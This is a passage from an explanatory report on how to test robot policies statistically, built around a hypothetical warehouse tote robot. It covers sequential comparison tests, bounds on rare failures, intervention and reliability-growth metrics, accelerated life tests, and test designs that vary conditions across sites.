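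*N* = (1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − Δ²))² / Δ²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 310 pairs if the releases disagree on 10% of them, and 780 if they disagree on 25%. (Arkhangelskiy prints the same formula but quotes 600 to 1,500 pairs, roughly twice what the formula gives.) The tote team would need about 2,300 pairs to distinguish a 99% release from a 98% one if the two releases fail independently.

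Robotics papers usually report far fewer trials. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 recent papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical and that none gave confidence intervals. With 14 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials needed when the difference between two policies is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparing policies on success and failure. STEP starts from a maximum number of trials and a total false-alarm risk, such as 5%, and spreads that risk evenly over the trials. Before the first trial, a computer works out which pairs of success counts should stop the test at each step, favouring pairs that two equally good policies would seldom produce.

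Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to two snapshots from one training run, which had folded a towel in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. Raising the maximum number of trials from 50 to 500 delayed the decision only to 23, so a team can set a high maximum without adding many trials. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests.

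Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to compare. Two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, a difference too small for STEP or the rival tests to confirm. Snyder and colleagues estimate that, if those were the true rates, a confident decision would take at most about 500 trials per policy. An undecided test doesn't show that two policies are equally good, though a seller whose new release has failed to beat the old one may present it that way.

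Graded scores can speed up a comparison because they separate a robot that nearly finished from one that never moved. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give each trial a score between 0 and 1 and multiply the evidence after each pair by

1 + stake × (new score − old score)

The stake is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts using only earlier trials. The test again stops when the evidence reaches 20. If the stake stays at 0.5 and the lead is 0.2 on every pair, the evidence grows by 10% each time and reaches 20 after 32 pairs.

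They tried the test on Barreiros and colleagues' results for large behaviour models. In simulation, it used 598 of the 2,000 available trials, while STEP needed 1,280 when the same trials were scored only as success or failure. On physical robots, it used 286 of 500 trials and STEP used 376. An older method for graded scores did about as well, using 604 trials in simulation and 260 on physical robots, so most of the saving came from the finer scoring. The new test had a clearer advantage on the continuous scores of RoboArena, another benchmark, where it separated four policies with 1,419 trials. The older method used 1,881 and could not separate two of them.

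A win on graded scores shows only greater average progress, so it cannot support the maker's claim about delivered totes. Both tests also assume independent trials, so stopping early after one good session remains just as risky.

### Comparing whole distributions of time

A success rate also discards the time each trial took. PhAIL keeps it by plotting the share of placements that the robot completed within *t* seconds, for every value of *t*. If the robot loses an object outside the bins, that placement counts as never completed, so the curve levels off below 100%. If time runs out during an attempt, PhAIL records only that the placement would have taken longer than the time observed.

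Arkhangelskiy trained four publicly available policies on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of work with wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The runs followed a blind, random order. The analysis covered about 995 runs, including 396 in which people controlled the same arm remotely. Even the best policy took about seven times as long per placement as the people did.

The benchmark compares two policies using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between their curves. It calculates this gap for each of the four objects and averages the results. To judge whether the average is larger than chance would produce, it repeatedly reshuffles whole runs, which preserves the correlation within each run.

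In repeated draws from the recorded data, the test distinguished GR00T from a policy named ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 runs per object. It reached the same threshold for OpenPI and ACT with 30 runs per object. Comparing the share of placements completed within 30 or 60 seconds did not distinguish either pair that often with up to 30 runs per object. OpenPI and GR00T were too close to separate, and Arkhangelskiy estimates that telling them apart would take about 45 runs per object.

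A gap between curves is not enough to establish which policy is better, because the ranking can depend on the measure. ACT tended to be quick when it succeeded but lost more objects, so its curve crossed the others. It ranked first on how often a policy beat the human time and third on average time. A warehouse operator has to decide which measure matters before seeing the results.

PhAIL covers one arm, one kind of task and four objects, and it used each policy's default training settings. One reviewer, who could see which policy was running, checked the timings in 42% of the runs. The test also raised false alarms in about 6% of checks instead of the intended 5%. Arkhangelskiy estimates that it needs about thirty times fewer runs than a paired test of success, but the pair formula above gives a figure closer to fifteen. Even that figure compares a test of timing with a test of success,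 and policies can differ in timing without differing in success. The tote team could use the method to detect a slower release, but not to support its 99% figure.

### Harms too rare to test for

The tote robot's maker might also want to claim no more than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the Poisson bound, that claim requires about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. This would take one robot 342 years of running day and night, or a hundred robots nearly three and a half years, with no change to their software during that time.

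Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the software failed at exactly that rate, ten thousand copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

One approach is to repair each fault as testing exposes it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the first few repairs reduced the chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program was good enough. Even if the trend held, finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

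The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers make similar mistakes. If joint failures happened once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none, and the team would believe a failure rate more than 300 times too low. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted. The case for independence is, if anything, weaker for two robot policies trained on the same demonstrations.

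Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found a similar limit by asking what a period without failures implies about future failures. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, then after *t* hours without a failure the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is therefore only one half, and the chance of surviving another million is about one in a thousand. They also considered combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that this helps but is still not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

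In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Showing a 20% improvement would take about five billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

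*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that the estimates of billions of miles rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. An exact method is better for such small counts, but it does not make testing before release practical, because the 275-million-mile estimate already comes from an exact calculation.

### What can stand in for the missing hours

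The first few million hours of testing can be more useful if the team starts with a justified belief about the system. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider the probability that a program contains no faults. If assessors can justify a 90% probability that a small safety program is free of dangerous faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, however long it runs. Tests then only have to address the remaining 10% probability that it does contain such faults.

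The 90% is the weak point. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents often turn out to be wrong. Assessors would struggle even to define "free of faults" for a learned policy, because nobody has written down the correct movement for every camera image. Good results from an earlier release are also prior evidence, but only to the extent that the new release behaves like the old one, and retraining may have changed that behaviour.

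Fleets in service accumulate more hours than any test programme could. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, have already driven hundreds of millions of miles. If 500 tote robots each worked 16 hours a day for 300 days a year, they would reach three million hours in 15 months. But if the maker released new software every month, each version would run for only 200,000 hours. Without a dangerous failure, that would support a claim of at most one such failure per 67,000 hours. People would also already be walking beside the robots while this evidence was being collected.

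Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that a fleet can still be acceptably safe if its makers correct each dangerous fault after it first appears and something outside the software usually prevents an accident. The number of accidents then depends on how many faults remain and how quickly the makers fix them, though each fix comes too late to protect the person who first encounters the fault. For the tote robot, Bishop's argument is a reason to report every near miss across the fleet and to be able to halt all the robots at once.

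The most practical answer is to make people's safety depend as little as possible on the policy. A separate safety function could read the laser scanner and cut power to the wheels whenever a person comes too close, whatever the policy commands. Suppose the policy drives dangerously towards somebody at most once in 100 hours, and the safety function fails at most once in 10,000 such events. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous failure of the whole system happens at most once in a million hours. The team can support the first figure with 300 hours without such an event, and the second with about 30,000 stops without a failure. A test rig making one stop every ten seconds would need about 83 hours. Each figure has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

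Repeating one easy stop 30,000 times on the rig would prove very little, because the discount for clustered trials applies here too. The stops have to cover different distances, speeds, floors, clothing and postures.

Engineers can inspect a small safety function much more thoroughly than a policy. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it, and that accurate reliability analysis requires a system with few interacting parts, which must fail in simple ways. A function that compares a distance with a limit can meet those conditions, but a neural network that interprets camera images currently cannot.

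Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the policy and the safety function fail independently, and Butler and Finelli's warning about joint failures also applies here. A tote held at the wrong height could hide a crouching worker from both the camera and the scanner. The policy would then be most likely to drive forward when the safety function could not detect the worker. The team has to search for such shared blind spots deliberately, because 300 ordinary hours would probably include no such case.

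## Testing repeated operation without resets

Three hundred hours of continuous work can expose problems that 300 hours of separate trials would miss, because somebody resets the scene before most trials. Resets are useful because they give every policy the same start, but they take up an operator's time, so some laboratories have automated them. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes one such system, AutoEval, which learns a separate policy for restoring the scene. Whether a person or a machine resets the scene, the robot never has to work in a scene that its earlier actions have disordered.

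The tote robot will start each job where the last one ended. If it leaves one tote at an angle, the next has less room on the belt. Its battery also drains and its motors warm up. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulation framework from Holiday Robotics, models how heat affects the motors. Current warms a motor's windings, which raises their electrical resistance. A motor already at its voltage limit then produces less torque, so an arm that lifts a 15 kg tote easily in the morning may struggle by mid-afternoon.

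Errors can also build up in the robot's memory. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Mahjong with three people and keeps a running record of the tiles. It finished 109 of 122 games without human help. Ten more needed minor help, such as someone straightening a tile, and three ended in failures that nobody could undo. In two of those three, the robot had misread a tile and then made an illegal move. A tote robot that wrongly recorded a delivery would likewise carry the mistake into later jobs unless a reset erased it.

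### A continuous run, step by step

In a continuous run, the robot repeats its job for a fixed time and people step in only when it cannot go on. The robotics company Tommoro Robotics sets out such a protocol in *Habilis-β* (2026), with runs of one hour. A version for the tote robot could work like this:

1. The team fixes the length of the run in advance, at one full shift or more. The robot starts with the shelves, battery and floor as a customer's staff would leave them.
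2. The warehouse system requests totes at the normal rate. Staff restock the shelves on the customer's schedule, whether or not the robot is struggling.
3. If a tote takes longer than three minutes, the team scores it as a failure. It leaves the robot alone as long as the robot can abandon that tote and go on to the next.
4. An emergency stop counts as an intervention, whoever presses the button, and so does a remote operator's click.
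5. The helper does only what the robot needs in order to restart, writes down what that was, and tidies nothing else.
6. When time runs out, the team records the tote in progress as unfinished.

The team needs to measure time in two ways. Throughput is the number of totes delivered per hour of the shift, including the time the robot spent waiting for help. MTBI should use only the hours in which the robot was running. Suppose the robot needs help four times in an eight-hour shift and waits half an hour each time. It ran for six hours, so its MTBI is 1.5 hours. Dividing the whole shift by four would overstate the MTBI as two hours, because it would count the time the robot was idle.

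The team should also check its counting equipment with the robot switched off. *HolidayFactory 1.0* includes such a test, which once recorded four "completed" jobs with no robot at work because a start zone was badly drawn. In a real warehouse, a conveyor sensor could similarly record a false completion whenever a worker puts a tote on the belt by hand.

### What counts as one intervention

Published intervention figures often measure different things. *UniIntervene* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of the robot's steps that a person controls. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) uses the share of time during which the robot has stopped or is asking for help. Mean time between interventions (MTBI) depends on the number of interventions. One 24-minute remote takeover occupies 5% of an eight-hour shift, as do 24 one-minute takeovers, but the MTBI is nearly eight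 hours in the first case and about 20 minutes in the second. A buyer who employs the operators needs both the number of interventions and their total duration.

The semiconductor industry settled similar arguments long ago with a specification called E10, which the trade body SEMI first published in 1986 and last revised in 2022. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, summarises its older definitions. An *assist* is an unplanned interruption that ends when a person or a host computer restarts the machine, with no replacement of parts beyond specified consumables and no lasting departure from specification. Any other unplanned interruption is a failure, and the two together are interrupts. Their rates add up:

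1 / mean time between interrupts = 1 / mean time between assists + 1 / mean time between failures

If the tote robot needs a nudge every ten hours and a new part every 250 hours, it stops on average every 9.6 hours. The 250-hour figure is true, but a seller who quotes only that leaves out nearly all the interruptions. E10 also counts restarts by the host computer, which would stop a maker from hiding assists inside its fleet software. The tote team could adopt that rule for restarts triggered from outside the robot.

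Testers should record planned maintenance separately from interventions, provided the claim lists it in advance. A robot driving itself to its charger does not count as an intervention, but each time a worker has to plug it in because it missed the dock does.

### One hour of Habilis-β

Tommoro tested its protocol on a humanoid robot that took one item with each hand from two full bins and dropped both into a box moving along a conveyor. The company compared its own VLA, Habilis-β, with other models, including π0.5 from Physical Intelligence. It trained two versions of π0.5. One learned from ordinary demonstrations, which stop after each success. The other learned from free play with the robot and long recordings in which people repeated the task without a reset.

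| Policy | Training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separate demonstrations | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and continuous recordings | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | Play and continuous recordings, sped up | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |

An MTBI of 137.4 seconds means about 26 interventions in the hour, or one for roughly every five completed tasks. The baseline with an MTBI of 46.1 seconds needed about 78. The tote robot's maker claims an MTBI of 28,800 seconds, about 210 times the best of these results.

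Tommoro designed the metric, trained the competing models and ran the test, so the comparison needs independent repetition. The headline result, 124 tasks an hour against 19, also mixes the effect of the model with the effect of its training data. Changing the data alone raised π0.5 from 19 tasks an hour to 79, which narrows the gap between the two models. That increase is useful evidence that a policy copes better with the conditions its earlier tasks leave behind if its training includes them.

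The difference in reliability between the retrained π0.5 and Habilis-β may be due to chance. In an hour of operation, the retrained π0.5 needed about 38 interventions and Habilis-β about 26. Two equally reliable robots would differ by at least that much about one time in six, even if every intervention were independent. For Habilis-β alone, the Poisson lower bound on the mean time between interventions (MTBI) is about 100 seconds.

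The protocol also resets the robot after every timeout, so each failed attempt counts as an intervention. The table's success rates confirm this, since 124 successes and 26 interventions give 82.7%. The protocol therefore gives no credit to a robot that could have put down the wrong item and carried on after the time limit. For this reason, the tote protocol scores a timeout as a failed tote and logs an intervention only if the robot needs help. Tommoro's staff also shuffled the bins after five interventions in a row, which broke up awkward piles that a warehouse might have left in place.

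MTBI can fall when a robot improves. In Tommoro's simulated runs, speeding up the demonstrations raised output from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour and the success rate from 76.8% to 78.5%. Yet MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because the faster robot made many more attempts and so had more failures per hour. A seller can also raise MTBI by slowing the robot down, since a robot that works at half speed will usually need help less often. An MTBI claim should therefore come with a minimum throughput. For the tote robot, one intervention per eight hours at 300 totes a shift is also one per 300 totes, and the maker should report both figures.

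### Why the run is the statistical unit

*HolidayFactory 1.0* includes a benchmark of seven simulated factory tasks, and its conveyor task resembles the tote robot's work. A job starts when a tote appears on a pallet and ends when the belt carries the tote upright into an X-ray tunnel. The scene is not reset between jobs, so one fallen tote may block the next ten.

The benchmark therefore treats the run as the unit of analysis, so 300 totes in one shift count as one observation of a shift. The reason for this rule is sound, but Holiday Robotics had not yet compared any policies on the benchmark, so it provides no measurement of how strongly jobs affect one another.

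The tote team can estimate the effect from its own logs. Suppose the robot works ten shifts, with a normal tidy-up between them, and needs 0, 0, 1, 0, 5, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1 interventions. Eight interventions in 80 hours give an MTBI of ten hours, but five came in one shift, perhaps after a spill. If interventions were independent, the variance between shifts should be about equal to the mean. Here the variance is 2.4, three times the mean of 0.8, so the 80 hours provide only about as much evidence as 27 hours with independent interventions. Ten shifts give at best a rough estimate of that ratio, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that such corrections can be unreliable with few runs.

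The team also needs to account for unfinished jobs. If it averages delivery time over completed totes only, a robot that gets stuck on difficult totes will look fast.

### Hardware that ages

A robot's hardware wears out with use, although its policy's code does not. New robots often fail early because of loose connectors or badly fitted parts. The failure rate then usually settles until cables, gears and gripper pads start to wear out. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, recount how an American military handbook for predicting the reliability of electronics came to assume a constant failure rate for each type of component. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out both early failures and wear.

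Adding up hours across many robots makes large numbers easy to produce. Sickler (2019), an employee of an automation vendor, writes in *The fake news about robots and their reliability* that makers of industrial robots claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. A maker could reach 100,000 hours by running 100 new arms for 1,000 hours each and seeing one failure. No arm would have run for more than six weeks, so the figure could not show whether the gears last 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.

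Field studies of complete mobile robots found far lower figures. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) drew on 13 studies of ground robots for search and rescue and urban combat. It found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what the studies counted as a failure. The most common sources of physical failure were control systems and the parts that act on the world, such as grippers and wheels. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) covered 15 models, including robots at the World Trade Center after the 2001 attacks and 13 robots in regular use over two years. These robots are more than twenty years old and worked in much harsher places than a warehouse, but their record still suggests that a whole robot should not be judged by the rating of its arm.

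More recently, Zhao and colleagues also attributed 11 of their Mahjong robot's recorded failures to unstable hardware, such as a hand that closed inconsistently, and nine to perception or reasoning. Minor hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous operation in a day. The tote robot's threshold may be quite different, since this result comes from one robot doing delicate work. But even a five-hour run would have been too short to reveal the Mahjong robot's threshold, and a one-hour run could not reveal a threshold of this kind.

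Repair time matters as well as the number of breakdowns. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) reports that breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs often shaped its author's experiments. If the tote robot breaks down every 250 operating hours and then waits 50 hours for a part, it is available 83% of the time (250 / 300). Weidman separates the time a technician spends on the repair from the total time until the machine is working again, which includes waiting. Buyers should ask for the total time.

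*Accelerated life tests* wear parts out faster than normal use would. The tote robot closes its gripper about 300 times a shift, which makes 180,000 closures in a year of 300 days with two shifts a day. A bench rig that closes it every three seconds reaches that total in 150 hours. Engineers can also raise the load. By the usual formula for ball bearings, life falls with the cube of the load, so a 50% heavier load wears out the bearing about 3.4 times as fast. Both methods work only if the part fails in the same way as it would in service. A gripper pad that overheats from rapid cycling may melt before it wears thin, and engineers would then learn little about how long it would last in a warehouse. The international standard IEC 62506 covers these methods.

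### Why fixed failures stay in the count

Engineers improve a robot by testing it, finding out why it failed, changing the design and testing again. They call the improvement *reliability growth*. *MIL-HDBK-189C*, the US military's handbook on the subject, distinguishes a *repair*, which restores the machine with an identical part, from a *fix*, which changes the design, the manufacturing or the operating procedure. If the tote team replaces a torn gripper pad with an identical one, the failure stays in the count and the test continues. If the team switches to a tougher pad, the robot becomes a new version and the count restarts.

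Deleting old failures from the record while keeping the hours overstates a robot's reliability, though the maker will be tempted to do it. Suppose a robot has 1,000 rare defects, each of which stops it once in 8,000 hours on average, so that together they stop it about every eight hours. A 96-hour test will reveal about twelve of them. If the engineers fix all twelve perfectly and delete the failures, the record will show 96 hours without an intervention. But the robot will still have 988 defects, and its true MTBI will have risen only from 8 hours to 8.1.

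Real robots usually also have a few common defects, so fixing those helps more. Even so, the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence systems, reports that two methods that discount fixed failures were strongly biased upward in simulations. The bias was worst when true reliability was improving only modestly.

Fixes are also rarely perfect. The *fix effectiveness factor* is the share of a defect's failure rate that a fix removes. *Reliability Growth – Example*, a sample plan from the Pentagon's test office, sets a goal of addressing at least 80% of the initial failure rate with fixes that are 70% effective on average. At those values, the fixes remove 56% of the failures, so the time between failures can grow by a factor of at most 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. A fix can also introduce new defects. The National Research Council warns that late changes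 often cause problems where parts connect, because the designers did not foresee every effect.

A widely used model of growth assumes that the expected number of failures after *T* hours of testing is

*N*(*T*) = μ*T*^β

where μ sets the scale and β is below 1 if the machine is improving. The current failure rate is then β*N*(*T*) / *T*. If the tote robot needs ten interventions in its first 100 hours and ten more in the next 300, β is 0.5. The overall MTBI is 20 hours, but the model puts the current value at 40.

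That estimate is useful for deciding whether the robot is ready for its final test, but it is too weak to replace the test. The curve rises smoothly even when nobody is changing the system, while real improvements come in steps. The model also assumes that conditions stay the same. The National Research Council gives the example of a system whose makers fix its cold-weather faults and then test it in the heat, where its reliability may fall despite the fixes. *MIL-HDBK-189C* therefore bases demonstrated reliability on the system actually tested and uses separate projections for future versions.

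### Long runs for the tote robot

The tote programme should begin with a growth phase, in which engineers fix whatever they find and none of the hours count towards the claim. They then freeze the hardware and software. For the final test, four robots could each work two back-to-back eight-hour shifts a day for five days, for a total of 320 hours and about 12,000 totes. Heat and clutter from the first shift carry over into the second, so each robot's day counts as one 16-hour run, and the test has 20 runs. The Mahjong robot began to deteriorate after five and a half hours, and each tote run would continue for more than ten hours beyond that point.

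If interventions were independent, the Poisson bound would allow up to 29 in 320 hours. If they cluster as in the ten-shift example, where the variance is three times the mean, the limit drops to about 21. The robot would then have to average about 15 hours between interventions to support a claim of eight hours. Short, varied sessions remain the more efficient way to test the 99% success rate.

The four robots should come from ordinary production, with no more running-in at the factory than customers' robots get. Two of them should have grippers and wheels that have already done a year's work on a bench rig. The team should stagger the test dates, because a single network outage could otherwise stop all four robots and be counted as four separate failures. The schedule should also include night crews and a restart after a weekend.

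*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises teams to plan from the start to log missed dockings, network drops, clock drift and recovery times after failures. The tote team should also log motor temperature, battery charge and the age of each wearing part, so that it can tell whether a worn motor or a policy error caused a failure. It should publish the results for each robot, because a buyer might receive one that performs much worse than the average. An average of 16 hours could come from four similar machines, or from three that rarely stop and one that needs help every five hours.

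## Varying lighting, objects and layout

Even 320 hours in one warehouse are weak evidence about the next customer's building, where the floor may be shinier and the afternoon sun may come in through the loading doors. To learn how much such differences matter, the team has to vary them deliberately. It turns each of the written operating conditions into a *factor*, something the testers can set, and picks a few *levels*, the values they will set it to. "The aisles are lit" is too vague to test, but the team can set the light at the front of the shelf to 100 or 800 lux and check it with a meter. The maker should then put the same range in the claim. Six factors for the tote robot might be:

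| Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|
| Light level at the shelf | 100, 200, 400 and 800 lux |
| Light direction and flicker | Overhead; low sun from the side; a lamp glaring into the camera; a flickering lamp |
| Gripper camera | As calibrated; tilted 2°; tilted 5°; shifted 1 cm |
| Tote type | Grey; black; clear; white with a glossy label |
| Tote pose | Square to the shelf; turned 15°; pushed to the back; overhanging the front |
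| Clutter | None; other totes touching; loose plastic film; a hanging strap |

The levels should include both ends of the range and at least one ordinary value. They should also include changes that people barely notice, such as lamps that flicker too fast for the eye to see but still leave dark bands in a camera image. Floors, shelf layouts and backgrounds are hard to change in a working warehouse, so the team varies them mainly by testing in other buildings.

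### Four ways to combine the conditions

Six factors with four levels each make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. At five minutes per trial, including set-up, trying each combination once would take 341 hours, or about 43 shifts. The full set would include every *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, the robot might handle clear totes in good light and grey totes in dim light, but fail to find a clear tote in dim light. Running every combination is practical in simulation, or on a real robot if there are only two or three factors.

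Changing one factor at a time takes only 19 settings: the ordinary one and 18 that each differ from it in one respect. This design is the best for finding causes, because if success falls when the testers have moved only the camera, the camera position is responsible. With 30 trials per setting, the team has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure in any setting where the robot fails one time in ten. But the design never tests combinations, such as a clear tote in dim light. Several conditions often change together in real use, and Gao and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to identify what the robot must adapt to.

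A *pairwise covering set* finds many interactions cheaply. It is a list of settings in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. With three factors of two levels, four settings are enough instead of eight:

| Setting | Light | Floor | Tote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Matt | Grey |
| 2 | Bright | Shiny | Clear |
| 3 | Dim | Matt | Clear |
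| 4 | Dim | Shiny | Grey |

The six-factor example has 240 pairs of levels to cover (15 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of levels). Each setting covers 15 of the 240, so the team needs at least 16 settings, and in practice about 20. If the robot fails in one of these settings, the team returns the factors to their ordinary levels one by one until the failure disappears.

Twenty settings can cover at most 400 of the 1,280 possible combinations of three levels, so the team may miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine. The team also has to repeat each setting. If a pair of conditions makes the robot fail only 30% of the time, a single trial will probably miss the problem, but ten trials will miss it only about 3% of the time. Running all twenty settings ten times takes 200 trials. Vincent and colleagues warn that human intuition is often unreliable about which unfamiliar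 settings will harm a policy, so engineers who save time by testing only the conditions that worry them may miss others that matter.

None of these three designs directly estimates how often the robot will succeed in service, because rare and common conditions appear about equally often in them. To estimate that, the team needs *random sampling* from the expected conditions of use. It could draw totes and times of day at random from a month of a customer's records and recreate those conditions. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the sampling rule before the first trial. Rare conditions seldom appear in a random sample, however. A condition that affects one tote in 200 has a 22% chance of never occurring in 299 trials.

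The tote team could therefore start with the pairwise set, find the cause of each failure by changing one factor at a time, and save random sampling for the final version of the robot.

### Why hard trials need reweighting

Suppose the team has run 500 trials, most of them under deliberately hard conditions, and knows from the customer's records how often each condition occurs:

| Condition | Trials | Successes | Success rate | Share of totes in service |
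|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 199 | 99.5% | 94% |
| Low sun on the shelf | 100 | 90 | 90% | 3% |
| Crowded shelf | 100 | 95 | 95% | 2% |
| Clear tote in dim light | 100 | 70 | 70% | 1% |

The robot succeeded in 454 of the 500 trials, or 90.8%. That figure reflects the team's choice of trials, since clear totes in dim light make up 20% of the test but 1% of the work. To estimate the field rate, the team multiplies each success rate by the share of totes it applies to and adds the results:

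0.94 × 0.995 + 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.70 ≈ 0.988

The robot would therefore fail with three or four totes per shift instead of the 28 that the raw average implies, but its success rate would still be just below the claimed 99%. At another warehouse, where low sun reaches 20% of the totes and only 77% are ordinary, the same results give a success rate of 97.2%. A maker who quotes every customer the same field rate assumes that their warehouses all have the same mix of conditions.

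Most of the uncertainty in the 98.8% estimate comes from the ordinary trials, because they carry 94% of the weight. One failure in 200 trials is only enough to support a claimed success rate of a little under 98%, even before allowing for the harder conditions. More trials with clear totes would help the engineers improve the robot but would barely make the estimate more precise.

Reweighting also requires the trials within each row to be typical of that condition. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used software that learned from earlier simulated trials which scenes were likely to cause a policy to fail. The GR00T-N1.6 model's success rate at picking up objects was 34.7% on those scenes, compared with 64.4% on scenes chosen by a baseline method. The lower figure shows that the model's weaknesses are easier to find than the baseline suggested, but a test team cannot convert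 it into a field success rate without knowing how often such scenes occur in use. Reweighting also cannot make up for a condition that the team never tested.

### What controlled tests have found

The Colosseum, a simulation benchmark from 2024, was an early systematic test of this kind. It varied 14 factors, including object colour, lighting and camera position, across 20 tasks for a robot arm. Changing one factor lowered the success rates of five models by 30% to 50%, and changing many together lowered them by at least 75%. The larger drop doesn't prove that the factors interact, because three independent drops of 40% would together produce a drop of 78% (1 − 0.6³).

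The effects varied much more on LIBERO-Plus, where moving the camera or changing the starting pose reduced performance far more than changing the background.

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, tested three VLAs from Physical Intelligence that had learned from recordings of real robots. In simulation, the models had to put a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl. Their success rates under some of the changes were:

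| What changed | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposed image | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Object moved by up to 20 cm | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Object moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

Moving the wrist camera hurt all three models' performance more than moving the external camera did. This gives the tote team a reason to test what happens after someone knocks the gripper camera out of position.

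Yang and colleagues' results support robustness to lighting only for π0.5, although they describe the models as robust, with success rates of 90% to 100%. The older π0 failed every trial with moving shadows or an overexposed image. A maker therefore still needs to test lighting even if another company's model, or its own earlier release, coped with it.

Small differences between the rows may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues note that after ten trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The two tasks were easy. On the benchmark's full set of 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded 28.0% of the time with the standard instructions and 15.3% with vaguer ones. Most of the models also did worse with more objects on the table.

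### Why new sites matter more than more trials

Tests that vary one factor at a time cannot show how the robot will perform in a building where the floor, shelves, lamps and background all differ at once. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes the biggest challenge in robotics as doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. Repeating trials at one site gives a more precise success rate for that site, but does not show how much the rate varies between sites.

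The typical error in an estimate of the average success rate across sites is roughly

√(*s*² / number of sites + *p*(1 − *p*) / number of trials)

where *p* is the average success rate and *s* is the typical spread between sites. Suppose the tote robot averages 98% and its rate typically varies by two percentage points from one warehouse to another. After 3,000 trials in one warehouse, the typical error is 2.0 points, and further trials there will hardly reduce it. With 30 trials in each of twenty warehouses, it is 0.7 points from a fifth as many trials.

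The maker should pick the warehouses at random from the kinds of customer it intends to sell to, because customers who volunteer may have unusually tidy buildings. Even then, an average across sites doesn't guarantee how the robot will perform for any one customer. To show that the robot meets its target in at least 90% of warehouses, the maker would need it to do so in all of 29 randomly chosen warehouses, by the same zero-failure rule that applies to trials. Showing a 99% success rate in each warehouse would take at least 299 trials there, so few makers could run enough trials to support such a claim.

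### Thirty unfamiliar homes

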